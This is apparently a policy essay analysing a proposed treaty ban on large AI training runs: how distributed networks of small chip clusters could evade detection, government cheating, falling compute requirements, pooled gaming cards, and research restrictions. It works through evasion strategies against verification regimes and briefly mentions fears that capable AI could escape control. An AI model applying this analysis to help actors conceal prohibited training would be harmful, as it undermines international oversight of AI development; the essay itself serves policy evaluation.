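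The yearly risk at each site probably also depends on maintenance. At the failure rate of Meta's Llama 3 run, about one per 50,000 chip-hours, the two-node network would have about 11 failures in two years and the 34-node network about 190. Not every failure requires a new part, but for some the owner would have to bring in technicians or turn to the repair trade, which the MIRI drafters want governments to watch.

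Finding one site would not necessarily stop the run. With 34 sites and a 1% yearly risk of discovery per site, the expected loss over two years is less than one site. Decoupled DiLoCo and similar methods can continue after such a loss, so the run would barely slow down if investigators could not trace the other nodes. If only one discovery in ten led them to the rest of the network, the chance of stopping the run would match the 0.1% column of the table, which gives 7% for 34 sites and 71% for 625. A two-node network is more fragile because losing one node halves its speed.

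### Private groups and governments

A private group has to hide from its own government, which can demand sales records from chip makers and distributors, interview the technicians who build data centres, send undercover agents to buy or sell chips, and pay people to hand their chips over. The MIRI drafters rate undercover operations and black-market monitoring as very useful against clusters of 100 H100-equivalents, and even against clusters of 16. A group that began assembling its network after the ban would have to evade all of these methods. Its best chance would be to use chips it had bought lawfully before the ban, for which the only evidence might be an old invoice.

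A government that signs the agreement and cheats could hide chips much more easily, since it controls the police who are supposed to search its territory. Foreign inspectors would depend on intelligence, challenge inspections and samples of sales data. Scher and colleagues argue that even a classified project would probably have bought its chips through traceable channels at some point. That is plausible for tens of thousands of chips, but spot checks on invoices could easily miss a few hundred, especially if the government set them aside before the agreement took effect.

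Uncertainty about national totals makes such cheating harder to detect. The low and high ends of Epoch AI's range for chips smuggled into China differ by 1.3 million H100-equivalents, 17 times what Rahman's largest network needs. The United States could not use such estimates to prove that China had declared all its chips. China would have similar difficulty checking the United States, where 72% of the computing power sold since 2022 has ended up, according to Bogaart and colleagues.

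A government may not need distributed training. The 544 H100-equivalents in the 34-node network would fit in one building and draw about 0.8 megawatts. In a single cluster, at the speed that MIRI's drafters assume, they would reach 10^25 FLOP in about seven months. Under the assumptions of the earlier calculation, 34 small sites operating for two years have a 50% chance of exposure. The single building would be safer unless its own chance of exposure were above about 69% a year. A guarded government site with a few hundred chips probably has a lower chance of exposure than that.

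Splitting the run still has the advantage that each small node looks lawful to an inspector, whereas an undeclared cluster of 544 H100s is an obvious violation. This matters most to a private group that expects the police to visit. For governments, the weakness in the ban is that its drafters doubt they could find sites with between about 100 and 1,000 chips. Improvements in low-communication training have little effect on that weakness.

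A country outside the agreement has no duty to register anything. The coalition would use export controls to try to keep it from getting chips, though the smuggling record suggests these would slow its purchases without stopping them. The coalition would then pressure the country with sanctions and visa bans. As a last resort, the draft would allow members to sabotage or bomb facilities if they had credible evidence that a country was trying to develop superintelligence. Many small sites would be useful to such a country mainly because they are harder to attack and provide weaker evidence than one large data centre.

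Members can also leave. The draft requires 12 months' notice, during which the departing country must give up or disable its registered clusters. That rule does not cover groups of 16 H100-equivalents or fewer, so the country could keep the hardware for a network of small nodes. The drafters point out that North Korea withdrew from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and continued its weapons programme despite sanctions.

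### Evidence that would narrow the range

Governments could measure the yearly risk of discovery with a blind trial. One team would set up a few dozen ordinary server rooms with 16 H100s each, and another would try to find them using the records and powers a treaty would provide. The MIRI drafters recommend paying for pilot verification projects, but the ones they suggest use satellite images and other open sources, which would reveal little about sites this small.

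The smuggling cases could also help measure how long detection takes. If the Super Micro and Megaspeed cases reach trial, the evidence may show when each scheme began, when officials first became suspicious and what alerted them. For a two-year training run, this delay matters as much as the share of smugglers who are eventually caught, because investigators who typically need three years would uncover the smuggling only after the model was finished.

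NVIDIA's location software could help count missing chips. If the company published what share of the chips it sold to overseas cloud companies had failed to report from an authorized site, governments would learn whether the unexplained share is closer to one in ten or one in ten thousand. At one in ten thousand, the world's late-2026 stock would contain about 5,000 unexplained H100-equivalents, too few for the 625-node network but enough for nine networks of 34 nodes.

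## Whether the ban must reach ordinary computers

A training-run ban is easier to accept if it affects only the companies and laboratories that own AI chips. But some critics expect that governments would have to extend it to ordinary computers, either because better algorithms would let a small machine train a powerful model or because many small machines could train one together.

### The argument that a ban leads to control of all computing

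Milton Mueller, who studies internet governance at the Georgia Institute of Technology, makes the broadest version of this argument. In a 2025 paper, whose abstract appears in The Living Library, he treats AI as one use of a worldwide system of connected computers, made up of data, computing power, networks and software. Mueller compared five proposals for governing AI with these four parts and concluded that governments can control what AI is able to do only if they control all four. That would mean "total control of distributed computing", his term for all computing on connected machines, not just distributed training.

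In an earlier paper, *Rethinking AI Governance* (2024), Mueller wrote that restrictions on the whole system would limit free expression, competition and the freedom to try new uses of computers. They would also concentrate power in ways that could backfire on the people who asked for the restrictions. He doubts that they would work, because no state has authority over the entire system, and he would regulate particular applications of machine learning instead.

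The MIRI draft touches on all four parts. It limits chips, counts chips that work together over a network as one cluster, and gives inspectors the code and data of monitored runs. But these rules apply only above certain sizes, so they fall far short of total control. Mueller's alternative would also not satisfy the ban's supporters, who fear that a sufficiently capable system would escape control whatever its developer built it for.

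Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue that a narrow rule could become a broad one. *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, opposes nonproliferation, meaning policies that limit who can obtain powerful AI. Monitoring data centres becomes less practical as training gets cheaper each year, and many organizations have already shared their code, data and methods. Governments would therefore need "increasingly draconian measures" to keep the restrictions effective. In a 2026 essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Narayanan and Kapoor add that one breakthrough in cheaper training could destabilize these restrictions. They would rather invest in resilience, for example by fixing software vulnerabilities and screening orders for synthetic DNA.

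Parts of their argument do not apply well to a global ban. They write that AI has no physical bottleneck like enriched uranium, but very few companies can make advanced chips. They also expect restrictions to gain only a few months because rivals quickly match the leading models, which is true while everyone is free to train. If a ban held, there would be no new leading models to match. Their point about falling costs is harder to answer, since a chip bottleneck matters less when a powerful model needs fewer chips.

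### How better algorithms would lower the limit

The drafters, Scher and colleagues, agree that training requires less compute over time, citing research showing that the amount needed for a model of a given ability falls about threefold each year. To keep the same control over abilities, the coalition would have to lower the cluster limit just as fast, from 16 H100-equivalents to about 5 after one year and fewer than 2 after two years.

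MIRI puts an H100 at 3 to 10 times the speed of most consumer PC hardware. At that speed, a home computer would take between about 100 and 320 years to perform 10^24 operations, while 16 H100s take two. If the compute needed falls by a factor of r each year, the cluster limit reaches a computer with the speed of h H100s after

years = log(16 ÷ h) ÷ log(r).

With a threefold fall a year, that takes 3.5 years for the faster home computers (h = 1/3) and 4.6 years for the slower ones (h = 1/10). A ban that restricted research would slow this down. If the fall were only 1.5-fold a year, the rate Rahman assumes under a ban, the limit would reach home computers in 9.5 to 12.5 years. If home computers also got faster by 6% a year, the rate Rahman assumes for chips, it would take 8.3 to 10.9 years.

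The drafters chose the limit of 16 H100s based on what was safe with the algorithms of mid-2025, and the amended draft keeps that limit. After 17 months of threefold algorithmic progress a year, the equivalent limit in December 2026 would be about 3.4 H100s, less than half of a standard eight-H100 server.

However, keeping abilities constant is a stricter aim than preventing a catastrophe. Grok 4 was trained with about 500 times the compute the draft allows, and it did not become a superintelligence. If training efficiency improves threefold a year, it would take 5.7 years before a run of 10^24 FLOP, the draft's limit, could match what Grok 4's compute could achieve in mid-2025. A two-year run on a home computer could match it after about 9 to 10 years of progress at that rate, or 25 to 28 years at 1.5-fold a year. The coalition might therefore leave the limit unchanged for some time. The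 drafters would object that nobody knows where danger begins, and that a limit set too high could be fatal.

Small computers are also limited by memory. NVIDIA's RTX 4090, a gaming card, has 24 gigabytes. At the 14 bytes per parameter that Rahman uses, it can train a model with 1.7 billion parameters, and the ideal amount of training for a model that size is only about 4.6 × 10^20 FLOP. Algorithms would have to become about 2,200 times more efficient before such a run matched one of 10^24 FLOP today. That would take 7 years if efficiency tripled each year, or 19 years if it grew 1.5-fold each year. These figures are rough, because a developer could shorten the wait by training the small model on more text than is ideal. But they suggest that estimates based on speed alone predict too early a date for home computers to become dangerous.

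### Newer estimates of progress

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a post revised in February 2026, collects three estimates close to the draft's figure. Epoch AI found that the compute needed for a given performance halves about every eight months, or falls 2.8-fold a year. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed about fourfold in 2025. The third estimate, about threefold, comes from *The Price of Progress* (2025), which measured the fall in the cost of running open models on given problems, rather than training them, and excluded the effect of cheaper hardware. Running and training costs often fall together, but a model can also become cheaper to run because its developer spent more on training it.

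Other estimates are higher. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* concludes that the compute needed falls several-fold a year and possibly tenfold or more, with large uncertainty. The highest estimate is from MIRI, the organization that drafted the ban. Its *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates a 60-fold fall each year, or a halving every two months. For each score on a broad index of AI ability, it fits a trend to the models that reached that score with less training compute than any earlier model. It then averages the trends, using weights that the author chose by judgment. The median trend gives a fall of about 16-fold a year.

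A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the post thinks 60-fold is too high but threefold is too low. The lower estimates cover only pre-training, so they leave out gains from post-training and distillation, both of which an evader could use.

But "catch-up" progress measures how quickly small runs reach abilities that some model already has. Much of this progress may depend on learning from larger models, and nobody could lawfully train new ones under a ban. Small runs could then quickly approach the best existing models without going far beyond them. The draft aims to stop AI from surpassing its current level, so the 60-fold figure probably overstates how fast the cluster limit has to fall. It still casts doubt on the threefold rule, because even the median would bring the limit down to home computers in less than two years.

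### Whether small runs gain as much as large ones

Some improvements help large runs far more than small ones. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* gives the example of a new method that halves the compute needed at about 10^15 FLOP but cuts it a thousandfold at 10^25. If most progress is like this, someone with a home computer gains less than trends among large models suggest.

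*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) presents evidence for this. An earlier estimate put the total efficiency gain over ten years at 22,000-fold. The researchers tested the main innovations in small models and found that all of them together gave only a 7.9-fold gain over an older design, at the performance that transformers, the standard design for language models, reach with 10^15 FLOP. At 10^16 FLOP, the ten-year gain might be only 20-fold, an average of about 1.35-fold a year. Hardware improved 32-fold over the same period.

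That is encouraging for the ban, but 10^16 FLOP is a tiny run. In two years, a home computer could perform between 6 × 10^21 and 2 × 10^22 operations, around a million times as many. Because that is much closer to the training limit than to the experiments, home computers would probably get most of the gains that large runs see. The finding is a better reason to expect uneven progress than to expect home computers to miss out on it. If past gains came mostly from a few new designs, the next large drop in the compute needed might come suddenly or not for many years. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone saved as much compute as about two years of ordinary progress.

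| Yearly fall in compute needed | Where the figure comes from | Limit reaches one H100 | Limit reaches home computers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.35-fold | Ten-year gain at 10^16 FLOP | 9.3 years | 13–17 years |
| 1.5-fold | Rahman's assumption under a ban | 6.8 years | 9.5–12.5 years |
| 3-fold | MIRI draft | 2.5 years | 3.5–4.6 years |
| 16-fold | MIRI's catch-up estimate, median | 1 year | 1.4–1.8 years |
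| 60-fold | MIRI's catch-up estimate, weighted mean | 8 months | 11–15 months |

### Pooling home computers

People can also train one model together by connecting ordinary computers. Volunteers have done this for years, using systems such as Hivemind and Learning@home. Folding@home showed how many people will lend their computers to a cause they like. Investors are interested too. Kryś and colleagues list funding of $43 million for Gensyn, $20 million each for Prime Intellect and Flower Labs, and $7.6 million for Pluralis.

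The number of gaming cards needed for 10^24 FLOP is smaller than one might expect. Suppose that

- each card has a tenth to a third of an H100's 16-bit speed;
- it achieves 25% of that speed, which is what a cluster working at 40% would manage if it lost as much efficiency as Pluralis-8B did;
- its owner leaves it running half the time;
- the run lasts a year.

With the slower cards, the run needs

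10^24 ÷ (99 × 10^12 × 0.25 × 0.5 × 3.15 × 10^7) ≈ 2,600 cards,

and with the faster ones about 770. The Pluralis-8B run gives a similar answer. Its 330 nodes performed about 2.6 × 10^22 operations in 40 days, so 1,400 such nodes would reach 10^24 in a year. Pluralis has already attracted more than 1,700 cards to another run, although it did not keep them for a year.

Memory is a bigger problem than the number of cards. The ideal model for 10^24 FLOP has about 80 billion parameters and needs about 1,120 gigabytes of memory during training. That would fill 47 24-gigabyte cards, and every piece of text would have to pass through all of them in turn. The network could instead train a model the size of Pluralis-8B, but to use 10^24 FLOP it would have to process 19 trillion tokens, almost 90 times the ideal amount for a model that size. The run would break the limit without producing an especially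 good model.

Home connections are also slow. A model with 80 billion parameters typically represents each token by about 8,000 numbers between layers, or about 130,000 bits at 16 bits each. The average American home could upload about 435 tokens a second in this form. A card holding one forty-seventh of the model could process between 3,900 and 13,000 tokens a second, so it would be idle at least about 90% of the time. Pluralis's 100-fold compression would remove this bottleneck if it works as well for a model ten times the size of Pluralis-8B.

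Toth and Oprisa (2026), in *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain*, try to avoid both problems. In ordinary training, the early layers cannot learn until the gradient has come back from the later ones. BlockTrain gives each block of layers its own task of recovering the correct text from a version with random noise added. Some blocks learn from very noisy versions and others from cleaner ones. A computer can then train one block without holding the rest of the model or waiting for it. To use the finished model, a program starts with pure noise and runs the blocks in order, each removing some of the noise.

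On a small collection of Wikipedia text, the model reached a per-byte perplexity of 3.89, compared with about 3.74 for one trained in the ordinary way. Each block used only a few gigabytes of memory. But the whole model has roughly 40 million parameters, judging by its dimensions, and would have fitted on any gaming card. The main tests also ran on A100s, which are data-centre chips. The experiment therefore shows that blocks can learn separately, but not that they can form a model too large for home computers to train otherwise.

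BlockTrain also has limits. When Toth and Oprisa divided the same 12 layers into 12 blocks instead of 3, perplexity in short tests rose from 9.0 to 15.3, so small computers cannot simply take smaller pieces. In a simulation of internet conditions, the model was as good as in perfect conditions when 86% of updates arrived in time, but waiting for that many made training almost five times slower. Quality dropped sharply when fewer than about 60% arrived in time.

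The draft would already make a pooled run illegal, because somewhere between 50 and 160 home computers exceed the cluster limit once their owners link them. Read literally, the rule also covers Folding@home, because it depends on the chips' capacity regardless of how they are used. The coalition would presumably exempt protein research, but it would then need a way to tell permitted volunteer networks from prohibited ones.

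Pooled home computers do not yet give governments a reason to monitor people's homes, because volunteer networks are hard to keep secret and an evader with money would rather buy 32 H100s. But the better a registry controls AI chips, the more attractive gaming cards become to evaders. If the ban succeeded with data-centre hardware, governments would come under pressure to extend it to consumer hardware.

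### Restricting research instead

MIRI's drafters do not want to extend enforcement to home computers as the limit falls. Scher and colleagues write that it is unclear whether anyone could monitor consumer computers, and that doing so is "certainly not morally desirable" even if it worked. Their doubt about whether it would work is reasonable. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out that power use alone cannot distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, and that no published study has measured how often such a test would give false alarms. Rahman and Tajdari's detector was right 98.2% of the time. If it were equally accurate on 100 million gaming computers, it would give about 1.8 million wrong results.

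The draft instead tries to stop the algorithms from improving. It restricts research on:

- training methods that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train;
- distributed or decentralized training that would work outside monitored facilities;
- training methods designed to get around the limits;
- better ways of manufacturing AI chips, and more efficient chip designs.

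An international research division would decide which of these subjects scientists could keep studying under supervision and which would be forbidden. Governments could not fund, host, teach or publish forbidden research. Monitored training runs could use only techniques on an approved list, so inspectors who found an unfamiliar method would know that someone had done secret research. Work on specific applications, such as drug discovery and climate modelling, would remain unrestricted.

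To enforce this, American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, track the employment of people who had worked on restricted subjects, and place auditors inside some organizations. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because they estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. But about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and tens of millions may have basic technical knowledge of AI. Scher and colleagues admit that a new approach to AI might need only a few researchers and ordinary hardware.

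The ban depends on how much these measures slow progress. The drafters want a halt that could last decades. The cluster limit would stay above the level of home computers for 30 years only if progress slowed to between 14% and 18% a year. At the 50% Rahman assumes, it would stay above that level for about a decade. The training limits would help slow progress, because researchers need large experiments to discover methods that help only at large scale.

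However, the drafters warn that AI able to do AI research could find more efficient algorithms even if the ban held, and that preventing this would require more intrusive controls on how people use models. In August 2025, they thought existing systems were not obviously capable enough for this to matter. Models have since taken on a growing share of AI companies' research, so that judgment needs revisiting.

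The restriction on distributed training comes too late to remove the main methods, because DiLoCo and its successors are already public. They are enough for the two-node network that exceeds 10^24 FLOP. A research ban could still prevent improvements that larger networks would need, such as ways to keep thousands of copies of a model from drifting apart. It would also stop useful work, since the same methods help companies keep a run going when chips fail and let universities combine their hardware.

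### From machines to knowledge

The drafters' solution is to supervise what scientists study, publish and teach instead of searching homes. This affects far fewer people than monitoring every computer would, but it affects them more deeply. The American Atomic Energy Act of 1946 is a precedent. Under it, information about nuclear weapons is secret from the moment anyone produces it, even outside government. Nobody knows whether this rule is constitutional, because in 1979 the government dropped the case that might have settled it.

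Encryption is a less encouraging precedent. Scher and colleagues cite the American export rules that restricted it until 1996 as an example of how a government might contain research, but Kapoor and Narayanan use the same episode as a warning. The government opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released encryption software, and protesters printed encryption code on T-shirts. Court rulings and executive action later reversed the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and commerce. Knowledge of encryption was hard to contain even then, and AI methods are much more widely known now than encryption methods were at the time.

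Mueller is right that limits on computing power cannot hold for long by themselves, because the draft also needs control over knowledge. But he overstates how far control has to extend. The table shows what the draft already covers.

| What the draft covers | What it requires | Who would notice |
|---|---|---|
| Groups of chips above 16 H100-equivalents in speed or memory | Registration, a declared site and inspections | Companies, universities, large volunteer networks |
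| Sales above one H100-equivalent | "Reasonable efforts" by governments to monitor them | Buyers of AI servers |
| Non-AI chips made with 28-nanometre or newer technology | Authorization and tracking of sales to countries outside the agreement | Anyone in those countries who buys modern electronics |
| Research on general-purpose AI, distributed training and AI chips | Supervision or prohibition | Researchers, publishers and teachers |

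Some of these rules already affect ordinary computers. Chip makers introduced 28-nanometre technology around 2011, so the third row covers the processors in almost all recent laptops and phones. The draft leaves their sale unrestricted among its members, but a country that refused to join could have trouble importing them. The research rules could also slow improvements in consumer devices, because AI chips and smartphone chips share some production processes. The drafters suggest that the coalition might one day restrict research on consumer hardware that is good at training AI.

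The draft allows anyone to own a group of chips below the cluster limit, train a model with less than 10^22 FLOP, or run existing models. Its timetable for registering chips gives "Never" as the date for a single H100. The draft does not require monitoring of home internet connections or software on personal computers.

The wording is less clear about gaming cards. The draft defines AI chips as chips designed mainly for AI, but includes graphics processors in general and other hardware that people can effectively repurpose. It requires 14 days' notice and official approval before anyone transfers an AI chip, which, taken literally, could apply to the sale of a used gaming card. The drafters clearly do not intend that, and they leave the precise definition to an unwritten annex. Defining AI chips by the high-bandwidth memory that data-centre chips use would exclude gaming cards, while a definition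 based on speed would include more of them each time the coalition lowered the limit.
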